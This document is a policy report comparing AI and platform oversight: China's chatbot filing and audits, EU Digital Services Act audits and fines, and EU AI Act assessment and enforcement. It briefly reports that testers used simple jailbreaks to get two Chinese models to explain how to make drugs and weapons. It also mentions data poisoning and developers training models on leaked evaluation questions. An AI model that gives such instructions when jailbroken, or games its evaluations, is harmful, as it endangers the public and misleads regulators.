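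The standard's drafters argue that generative AI has brought many new risks and urgently needs minimum safety requirements. The CAC presents filing as a way to promote innovation as well as regulate it. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in 2024 to make the process cheaper for companies.

Outside critics see censorship as a main purpose of China's standards. The standards reflect Chinese leaders' concern about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025). In a test described in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, three Chinese chatbots answered the same sensitive questions, and all kept strictly to the official narrative. US officials found that models from Alibaba and DeepSeek repeated Chinese government positions more often than American models did, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's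 *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). The US government is not a neutral judge of a rival's models, but its results agree with the other test. The Chinese embassy did not address the findings and said that China was balancing development and security.

A high score for compliance with Chinese rules is also a poor guide to general safety. The Decoder reports that a lab at Fudan University in Shanghai gave a chatbot from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o 7.1 per cent. GPT-4o is unlikely to have been that much more dangerous, so the test probably measured mainly compliance with Chinese content rules.

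Testers easily got DeepSeek-R1 and an Alibaba model to explain how to make illegal drugs and weapons, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall*. They used simple jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Both models came out before the current standard took effect. But the standard might not have prevented this, because it requires companies to monitor for malicious inputs without setting a pass mark for resisting them.

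### Audits of personal information

The compliance audit is a separate procedure and covers companies whether or not they use AI. In principle, everyone who handles personal information must regularly audit their own compliance, as 段, 王 and 苑 (2025) explain in *《个人信息保护合规审计管理办法》五步合规方案*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun. Hao (2025) provides the detailed rules in English in *Administrative Measures for Personal Information Protection Compliance Audits*. The rules exempt state bodies, so they would not cover a police force's use of facial recognition, which the UK regulator has audited.

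An organisation that handles the data of more than 10 million people must carry out an audit at least every two years, using its own staff or an outside institution. The rules set no interval for organisations below that threshold. An earlier draft would have required a yearly audit from organisations handling the data of more than 1 million people and one every two years from all others, according to *《个人信息保护合规审计管理办法》评析* by 王, 王 and 颜.

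The authorities can order an audit by an outside institution in three situations: when a company's handling of data poses serious risks, when it may violate the rights of many people, or after a large enough security incident. An incident is large enough if it affects the personal information of more than 1 million people or the sensitive information of more than 100,000. For example, if a health chatbot leaked the medical questions of 150,000 users, the CAC could order an audit because medical information is sensitive. It could not order a second audit for the same leak.

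The company pays for the audit and chooses an institution in line with the authority's requirements. The institution's head and the lead auditor sign the report, which goes to the authority. The company must then correct the problems as the authority requires and report on the correction within 15 working days of finishing it. This deadline doesn't limit how long the correction takes, so the authority has to set a time limit for that. The rules do not require the company to publish either report.

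An audit firm and its affiliates may not audit the same organisation more than three times in a row, and neither may a lead auditor. With an audit every two years, a firm that began in 2025 could return in 2027 and 2029 but not in 2031. This limits how long an auditor can depend on one client, though six years is still a long time. The largest platforms must also set up a supervisory body consisting mainly of outsiders.

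For automated decisions, the auditor checks whether the results are fair, whether the company assessed the effects on people beforehand, and whether people can easily refuse a decision that significantly affects them. The auditor also looks for unreasonable differences in the terms customers are offered, such as higher prices based on their habits. These questions are closer to those in the UK's recruitment audits than to those in the chatbot tests, but the rules set no numerical criteria for them.

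### Refusals, removals and campaigns

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government knows how many services it has turned down. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust its model and try again. But a service that has not passed cannot lawfully launch, and in a fast-moving market a few months' delay may hurt a company more than a fine. The researcher Matt Sheehan therefore compares the process to licensing, while the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has described it as closer to simple registration. The repeated official tests support Sheehan's view, at least for services offered to the public. In the EU, by contrast, companies can carry out many of the legally required pre-sale assessments themselves.

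Most applicants who persist seem to succeed eventually. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the filing and 435 apps had registered under the lighter procedure, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Ten months later the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Recent successes include Apple's AI features for tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

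Apps must display the name and filing or registration number of the model they use, which makes it easier for app stores to help enforce the rules. In July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the necessary permits (解 and 赵, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). Huawei's app store now checks specifically for filings.

The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns that last several months. In three months of a 2025 campaign, the authorities removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content they considered illegal or harmful. Another campaign began in April 2026. Its targets included models without a filing, weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated content and "data poisoning", which means planting misleading material for AI systems to pick up. By early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents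 and other AI products and 26,000 accounts, and had removed over 6 million pieces of content, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). They also took down nine open-source datasets.

These totals are large but hard to interpret because they do not separate political content from fraud or pornography, or show how many of the 14,000 products had skipped the filing. Xinhua mentions no fines. The rules on personal-information audits do not set fine amounts and instead refer to the penalties in other laws.

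The provincial offices took other measures. The Beijing office removed apps and accounts, while the Guangdong office inspected companies on site and summoned some for warnings. The Zhejiang office had companies improve how their systems judge the meaning of a text and run frequent regression tests, which check that a change has not brought back old faults.

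## Yearly audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. China's regulators test chatbots themselves and publish only a list of those that passed. The DSA covers illegal content, advertising, children's safety and recommender systems, the algorithms that choose the posts, videos or products each user sees. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services one by one and supervises them. Nearly half of the companies that run them are not American (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

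Each designated service must assess its own "systemic risks" every year, including risks to elections, children and mental health, and take steps to reduce them. The auditor checks this work and the service's compliance with dozens of more specific duties.

### What the auditor has to establish

Article 37 of the Act sets out who may audit, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) explains how. The platform chooses and pays the auditor and must give it access to data, premises and staff. The auditor needs expertise in risk management and the relevant technology. It must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters from 12 months before the audit until 12 months after it, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The same firm can audit a platform for ten years in a row. China's rules on personal-information audits allow only three consecutive audits.

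The auditor must reach its conclusions with reasonable, not limited, assurance. To plan the work, it considers how likely the platform is to break a rule, how likely the platform's own controls are to miss the breach, and how likely the audit is to miss it too. Accountants often multiply these probabilities. If they are 50, 40 and 25 per cent, the auditor has a 5 per cent chance of overlooking a breach (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05). More testing by the auditor reduces only the third probability.

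Auditors can run experiments on a platform's algorithms. The Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and requires the largest ones to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. An auditor could check the second rule by creating 100 accounts that watch football and 100 that watch cookery, then switching them all to the unprofiled feed. If football makes up 40 per cent of the videos recommended to the first group and 5 per cent of those recommended to the second, the feed is probably still using the accounts' histories. YouTube's first audit report (Google, 2024) covers both rules.

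A platform's effect on an election is harder to test. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) discuss the advantages and drawbacks of quantitative and qualitative methods for auditing such broad risks.

For each duty, the auditor concludes that the platform complied ("positive"), complied but could improve ("positive with comments") or did not comply ("negative"). The auditor can also use the comments to criticise the benchmarks the platform uses to judge itself. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

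### Recommendations, replies and publication

Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the auditor to recommend specific measures and a time frame for them unless the audit opinion is positive. The platform then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report". For each recommendation, the platform must say what it will do, or explain why it will not follow it and what it will do instead.

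These replies vary in substance. X's second audit gave a "positive with comments" conclusion on bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms out of court. In its implementation report, X (2025) replied that the auditor had recommended no measures because X already had a process in place.

The next year's auditor can check whether the platform made the fixes it promised. The grading key in Google Play's second audit report (Google, 2025) has a separate category for breaches that Google had since fixed. These still count as negative because the platform did not comply for the whole period. This yearly check is more thorough than the follow-up to the UK regulator's recruitment audits.

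The platform sends its completed reports to the Commission and its national regulator. Within three months of receiving the audit report, it must publish that report, its risk assessment and its implementation report. If the auditor delivers the audit report on 27 August, the platform has until 27 September to adopt its implementation report and until 27 November to publish all three documents. It can remove confidential information from the public versions.

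This timetable delayed the first disclosures by more than a year. X gave the Commission its first risk assessment in September 2023, but platforms did not have to publish theirs until late November 2024, after the first audits. The Commission refused an earlier request for X's assessment, partly to protect the audit then in progress. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was not convinced that the audit justified a general presumption against disclosure. The Ombudsman closed the case by finding maladministration, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

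### Results of the first three rounds

Almost every platform has received a negative overall opinion. The table combines the overall counts from Compact (2026), a journal of the accounting firm KPMG's Dutch branch, with figures on the individual conclusions from KPMG (2026). KPMG sells such audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

| Round | Services audited | Overall opinions | Individual conclusions |
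|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 19 | 18 negative; Wikipedia was the exception | 72% positive, 17% positive with comments, 11% negative |
| 2025 | 23, with two reports not yet published at the time of the count | 19 negative, 1 positive with comments (Snapchat), 1 positive (Stripchat) | 79% positive, 15% positive with comments, 6% negative |

The two sets of results are compatible because one failure is enough for a negative overall opinion. If a platform had 50 duties and a 6 per cent chance of failing each one independently, its chance of passing them all would be about 5 per cent (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). A negative overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how badly a platform did. Many of these opinions were "qualified", an accounting term meaning that the platform complied except in stated respects. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports both qualified and fully adverse opinions in the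 first round.

A positive opinion can be hard to interpret too. Stripchat, a pornography site, was the only service with a fully positive opinion in 2025. That May, the Commission had opened an investigation into whether Stripchat and three other pornography sites did enough to protect children. An investigation does not establish a breach, and the Commission dropped Stripchat from its list of very large platforms around the same time. Still, the Commission was evidently more concerned about the site than the auditor was.

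The third round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026, when *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the reports published by then. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compared their child-protection measures with guidelines the Commission had issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that such checks would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

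The Pornhub case suggests that auditors don't always go easy on paying clients. It also shows that the procedure is limited, because the platform can give the same explanation each year and FTI cannot order it to do anything.

### Self-set benchmarks and missing conclusions

Critics object that platforms choose and pay their auditors. Even an unbiased auditor has to apply vague legal language. For instance, the Act requires platforms to process reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner without setting a deadline. A platform that promises to process 95 per cent of reports within a week might pass, while a faster one that promises to do so within a day might fail because it manages only 90 per cent.

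The delegated regulation requires the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses, so a platform can set itself easy targets. Auditors can reasonably say that they did not create this problem and that they can criticise a weak benchmark in their comments. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists the publication of these benchmarks among the useful features of the first reports. Once the benchmarks are public, outsiders can at least see which platforms have chosen easy ones.

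The Commission has been unsympathetic to complaints about vagueness. When X argued that it could not have known what one rule required, the Commission answered that the rule applied directly and that it did not have to issue guidance first. It added that harmful practices could continue for a long time if it had to write guidelines before enforcing anything.

Auditors have also declined to reach conclusions on matters that the Commission is investigating. KPMG describes overall conclusions as "constrained" by these investigations. Auditors have good reason to be careful, since the Commission may have evidence they lack and could contradict them a few months later. But the Commission presumably investigates the matters that worry it most, so readers get no independent conclusion on some of the most serious suspicions.

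This practice could also make platforms look as if they were improving. If auditors reached negative conclusions on 11 of 100 duties one year, then stopped judging five of those 11 because of an investigation, the next year's total would be six out of 95. The negative share would fall from 11 to about 6 per cent, as it did in KPMG's figures, even if the platforms fixed nothing. KPMG's figures probably also reflect real repairs, but the percentages alone cannot show how many.

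### The Commission's powers

A negative opinion does not by itself result in a fine. The Commission has to establish a breach itself before it can punish a platform. It can demand information, interview people and run its own tests. It then sends the platform preliminary findings, and the platform can reply. The platform can avoid a fine by offering commitments, which become binding if the Commission accepts them.

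Otherwise the Commission can order changes and impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €2.19 billion for a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion. If the company ignores an order, the Commission can add a penalty for each day of delay. The Act's wording of the daily limit is awkward, but the Commission describes it as 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or €5 million a day in this example. Peers instead gives it as 5 per cent of annual turnover per day, which would be over €1.8 billion.

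Breaches of the rules specific to the largest services also lead to "enhanced supervision". The platform must draw up an action plan that includes a commitment to an independent audit of the repairs. The Commission decides whether the plan is sufficient and monitors the work. If these measures fail, the Commission can start a procedure to block access to the service in the EU, but Peers notes that the threshold for this is very high and that a court is involved.

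### What the audits contributed to X's fine

In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, the Commission's first fine under the Act. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) covers three breaches. X misled users by selling its blue "verified" tick without properly checking who the buyers were, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The tick also affected recommendations, because X showed replies from paying accounts more prominently.

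The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and sent X its preliminary findings on all three breaches in July 2024. X didn't submit its first audit report until that September, so the audits did not start the case. X submitted its second report in September 2025, but the auditors reached no conclusions on the duties under investigation.

The first audit did, however, conclude that X complied with the Act's rule on advertising archives. The rule requires platforms to let people search the archive by several criteria and to provide an API, through which other software can retrieve the data. When the Commission accused X of breaking this rule, X cited the auditors' conclusion in its defence.

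The same audit report contained evidence against that conclusion. The auditors recorded no breach, even though they had received an error message when they tried to use the API and had described the search output as "overly challenging for the average user".

The Commission used both remarks against X. It also rejected X's argument that a positive audit protected the company, saying it did not have to accept an audit "at face-value". On intent, X argued that the audit confirmed that the rules allowed different interpretations. The Commission rejected this too and concluded that X had broken the rules at least negligently.

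Most of the Commission's evidence came from elsewhere. Its staff found that the archive made users wait 200 seconds for each report, even an empty one, and that bypassing the delay cut the wait to 15 seconds. Their attempts to use the API failed on several dates. A researcher at a Paris institute randomly sampled 250 advertisements that X had shown to French users and found only 58 per cent of them in the archive. The archive contained 5,768 (52 per cent) of the 11,045 advertisements in a larger sample from major advertisers.

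X replied that a bug had caused its API to fail and that it fixed the bug on 13 July 2024, the day after the Commission adopted its preliminary findings. X also objected that the French study was small, but the Commission pointed out that X had ignored the study's larger sample.

*What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) suggests that the Commission's decision on X rests mostly on evidence that outsiders could reproduce without confidential company data. X's auditors had much more access than an outside researcher, so they should have been able to find the same faults. The audit contributed supporting evidence, but the Commission would very probably have reached the same result without it.

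The decision required X to tell the Commission within 60 working days how it would correct the misleading ticks, and to correct them within 90. X also had 90 working days to submit an action plan for the other two breaches. The plan had to provide for an independent audit of the fixes, name the auditor, and describe the audit's method, timing and follow-up.

That audit should be harder to pass with a broken tool, because the Commission's list of expected changes is much clearer than the general requirement for a "searchable and reliable tool". For example, users should be able to search the archive by an advertisement's content or by who paid for it, and see the results without downloading a file.

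The Commission did not publish its reasoning at first. The US House Judiciary Committee obtained the decision with a subpoena and published it in January 2026 (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *EU Decision Behind €120M Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers*). The Commission published it months later (MLex, *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*). Before the decision became public, people could read that auditors had approved X's advertising archive, but not the Commission's full reasons for disagreeing.

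### The larger fines of 2026

In 2026 the Commission fined two online marketplaces based in China over the sale of illegal products. It fined Temu €200 million and, in July, AliExpress €550 million, the largest penalty under the Act so far. According to Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, AliExpress called its fine disproportionate and said the Commission had not given it enough credit for improvements. The company had until 20 October to submit an action plan.

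In the AliExpress case, the Commission went beyond transparency and examined whether the company had assessed its risks properly. It found that AliExpress had not adequately assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products, and had overestimated how well its system detected and removed illegal ones, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*. *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that the Commission examined the recommender and advertising systems.

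If a marketplace says its software catches 90 per cent of illegal listings, an auditor could test the claim by posting 200 harmless listings that resemble illegal ones and counting how many the software removes. If it removes only 120, the true rate is probably closer to 60 per cent.

The audits did not start these cases either. The Commission opened its investigation of AliExpress in March 2024, before the first round of audits, and its investigation of Temu in October 2024, before Temu's first audit. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), which announced the larger fine, does not mention an audit.

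Private lawsuits can also force changes to recommender systems. Fabbri describes how the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over the rule that users must have access to a feed not based on profiling. The court ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram, and Meta introduced a new interface in the Netherlands. It is still unclear how far individuals can enforce the Act in court across the EU.

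In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced that it had preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the Act. TikTok can still respond or offer commitments before the Commission makes a final decision.

### ChatGPT and other generative AI

The audits increasingly concern generative AI. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies treated it as an emerging threat in their 2025 risk assessments, but considered its effects on many kinds of harm in 2026. Google added the risks of people discussing suicide with AI or forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70 per cent of them automatically. But it was unclear how many AI-generated videos went unlabelled, so this figure does not show how well the labelling worked.

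The Commission is investigating X over the risk that its chatbot, Grok, generated sexual images of people without their consent. In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mainly discussed images made elsewhere and then posted on X. An auditor could reasonably ask whether that assessment is complete, but X's auditors may not answer that question if they again decline to judge matters under investigation.

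On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). It is the first standalone AI service that the Commission supervises directly under the Act, according to Brandstätter and Tar's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (2026).

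The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms on the same day, bringing the total to 28 services. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives January 2027 as the deadline for the three to comply, while PPC Land gives the end of December 2026. ChatGPT's first audit should therefore finish around the end of 2027, and the public may not see it for up to three more months. OpenAI will choose the auditor and supply the benchmarks for judging, for example, whether ChatGPT responds safely to a user who mentions suicide.

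## Assessment and enforcement under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the models behind them, whereas the Digital Services Act regulates large online services, whether or not they use AI. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. A "high-risk" system, such as software that scores job applicants, will have to go through a conformity assessment before it is sold, and public authorities will be able to order it corrected or withdrawn afterwards. A general-purpose model, such as one behind ChatGPT, needs no approval before release, but the European Commission can demand documents about it, test it and fine its developer.

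The Commission can already use its powers over general-purpose models. The high-risk rules will start later because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with the changes marked.

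### Who may assess their own systems

The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to a list of sensitive uses that includes biometrics, education, hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. They will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, to AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys that fall under certain EU safety laws. This AI is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the safety law requires a third-party assessment.

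For nearly all the sensitive uses, the provider (usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) does the assessment itself. It checks its own quality management, compares its technical file with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as the file describes. No outsider has to read the file before the system is sold. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and normally registers the system in an EU database.

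Biometrics is the only sensitive use for which a provider may need a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to carry out third-party assessments. The category covers software that identifies people at a distance, sorts them by sensitive traits or infers their emotions. A provider can still choose to assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. The provider must use a notified body if no such standards exist or if it has applied only part of them.

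Manufacturers of products covered by EU safety law follow the assessment procedure they already use, with the AI requirements added. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by applying harmonised standards. That option will remain for products with high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also applies standards covering all of the Act's technical requirements for AI.

The 2026 amendment narrowed the Act's product rules. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. AI requirements for industrial machinery will instead come through the machinery law, by August 2028.

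Providers also make the first decision about whether the rules apply. A company can conclude that its hiring software isn't high-risk because, for example, it only sorts applications by date. The company must document its reasoning and register the system, though the amendment reduced the information required for registration. An authority can later overrule the company, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

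Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a system before the relevant start date, it can keep selling the system without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A CV screener launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they do not change.

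### From technical file to certificate

Suppose a company sells cameras that compare the faces of people entering football stadiums with a list of banned supporters. This is remote biometric identification, and the company can sell it for this purpose only where EU and national law permit the use. If no complete set of harmonised standards exists, the company needs a notified body and can choose any that is designated for this type of system. Under the amendment, the designation uses a list of codes, with one for remote biometric identification and another for AI that processes images and video.

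The company submits its technical file and quality management documents. The file has to describe the system's purpose, design, training data, test results, known risks and logging, and explain how people oversee the system. The Act generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt.

The company's tests show a false match rate of about 0.018 per cent. The notified body asks for the results by ethnicity and learns that the system wrongly matches one in 10,000 white visitors but one in 2,000 visitors from ethnic minorities. At a game with 24,000 white visitors and 6,000 minority visitors, the system would average 2.4 false alerts for the white visitors and 3 for the minority visitors. Minority visitors would make up a fifth of the crowd but more than half of those wrongly flagged.

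The Act sets no maximum error rate, so the notified body has to judge whether a system's error rate is acceptable for its purpose. It can demand more evidence and, if it finds the company's tests unsatisfactory, must run adequate tests itself. It can get full access to the training and test data where relevant. It can see the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

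In this case the notified body refuses the certificate because the training images included too few people from minorities. It must give detailed reasons. Because the fault is in the training data, the company has to retrain the system before applying again. The company can appeal. It would have difficulty finding a more lenient assessor, because it may not apply to two notified bodies at once, and notified bodies must tell each other about certain refusals.

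The retrained system wrongly matches one in 10,000 visitors in each group, and the notified body issues a certificate. Certificates last up to four years for the listed sensitive uses and up to five for regulated products, and a provider can renew one after a reassessment. During that time, the notified body periodically audits the company's quality management and may test the system again. The company must tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect compliance.

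If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw its certificate, unless the company fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. This is a stronger consequence than a negative audit opinion under the Digital Services Act, because the company cannot lawfully keep selling the system without a valid certificate.

The client pays the notified body, as in most commercial audits. The Act prohibits notified bodies from designing, selling, using or consulting on the systems they assess. Authorities can fine a notified body that breaks these rules or withdraw its designation.

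If the customer is a police force or an immigration authority, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For these systems, that is usually the national data protection regulator. This removes the commercial incentive to please a client, but the regulator would later have to enforce the rules on a system it had approved.

### What happens after a fault appears

In 2029 the stadium company releases an update that makes the software declare a match more readily, so that fewer banned supporters get in. False alerts rise from about three per game to 30. The company does not tell its notified body, and several supporters complain to the market surveillance authority.

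The authority evaluates the system against the Act's requirements. It can obtain the technical file and the training data, as well as the source code if testing and documents prove insufficient. The company should also have reported any serious incident, normally within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a supporter's wrongful exclusion might qualify.

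If the authority finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. Withdrawal stops further sales, while recall also covers systems that customers already have, for instance by disabling them. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. That should be enough time to reverse an update but probably not to retrain a model, so a company whose system needs retraining might have to withdraw it in the meantime. The authority also informs the notified body, which can then reconsider the certificate.

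If the company does not act in time, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The authority must notify the Commission and the other EU countries, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must take appropriate measures too.

If another country objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission consults the authority and the company and must decide within six months of the original notification. If it supports the measure, all EU countries must restrict the system; otherwise, the first country must lift its measure. This process prevents one country from closing its market without good reason, but stadiums elsewhere might keep using the faulty update for more than half a year.

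If a system meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, an authority can also require the company to remove the danger. The Commission then reviews the measure.

### Late standards and assessors

The EU attributed the postponement mainly to delays in finishing the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Neither the amendment nor the Commission's August 2026 announcement that enforcement had begun gives the number of finished standards or designated notified bodies.

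These delays make each other worse. Without standards, every provider of a high-risk biometric system needs a notified body, and the notified bodies have less guidance on what to accept. The amendment is meant to relieve the shortage by letting bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, if earlier checks covered their independence and expertise. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Bodies that apply under both the AI Act and a product law can use a single procedure if the product law provides for one.

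Using existing assessors is sensible, but a body that has tested heart monitors for years may have little experience with neural networks. The Commission must issue guidance by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI and product rules, a year before the product rules start.

### The size of the fines

National authorities can impose most fines for AI systems, under penalty rules that each country writes within the Act's limits. The Commission fines developers of general-purpose models. The table shows the maximum fines for a large company with worldwide turnover of €2 billion.

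| Breach | Maximum, whichever is higher | At €2 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €140 million |
| Most other duties for AI systems, including high-risk ones | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
| Misleading an authority or notified body about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including duties to supply documents and access | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |

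Small and medium-sized companies pay at most the lower of the two amounts for breaches involving AI systems. The amendment extended this limit to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, but not for prohibited practices. The Act has no similar concession for developers of general-purpose models.

The prohibitions already apply. Since 2 December 2026 they have covered systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without consent. A company breaks the rule if it designed its system for this purpose, and can also break it if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company has no adequate safeguards against it.

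### Where the AI Office replaces national authorities

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is now the market surveillance authority for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for those that form part of a very large platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds. The amendment makes exceptions for areas including regulated products, critical infrastructure and certain systems provided by police or banks.

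The AI Office can enter and seal premises in the EU, appoint outside auditors, and order a company to explain its system. It can also make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. It must publish its decisions and name the companies. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

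If one of these systems needs a third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for it but entrusts the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly, so the body has a reason to satisfy the Commission as well as the provider.

Under the amendment's preamble, the risk assessments and yearly audits required by the Digital Services Act are the starting point for assessing AI within large platforms. According to the preamble, officials may also use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. An official who sees a troubling passage in a confidential audit of ChatGPT might therefore have to ask OpenAI for the same information again under the AI Act.

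### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with chemical weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control. According to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), only the AI Office can enforce these duties.

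The AI Office has been able to use its powers since 2 August 2026. Full enforcement against models that were on the market before August 2025 does not start until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

An investigation would normally begin with a request for documents. If the answers are insufficient, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can, after consulting a board of national representatives, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 92*, a request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and the possible fines.

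The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or have the model withdrawn or recalled. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

*Article 101* of the Act lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same maximum applies to refusing the Commission access to a model, so a developer with a dangerous model cannot count on a smaller fine if it hides it. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover, twice the AI Act's percentage.

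### What evaluators can see and how developers can respond

In March 2026 the European Commission drafted detailed procedures for evaluations and fines. The law firm CMS noted that the draft would let the Commission request source code, model weights and the infrastructure that runs a model. The final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), kept these powers. The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

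The Commission can ask for the same access that the developer's own employees have, including the ability to inspect and change a model's state while it runs, as long as the access is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests. Otherwise, the developer could learn the test questions and train the next version to answer them.

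The Commission must consider whether outside experts share ownership or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and protect confidential information. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the choice. The Commission appoints these experts, whereas large platforms choose their own auditors.

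Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes. The developer receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Generally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted file.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for documents, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. If a breach ended in September 2026 and the Commission requested documents two years later, it would have until September 2033. In October 2026 the Commission drafted similar rules for its new powers over AI systems, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*.

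The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if it sees an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This may be its most useful power against a dangerous new model, since an ordinary investigation could take longer than the model stays on the market.

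### Outside evaluation under the Code of Practice

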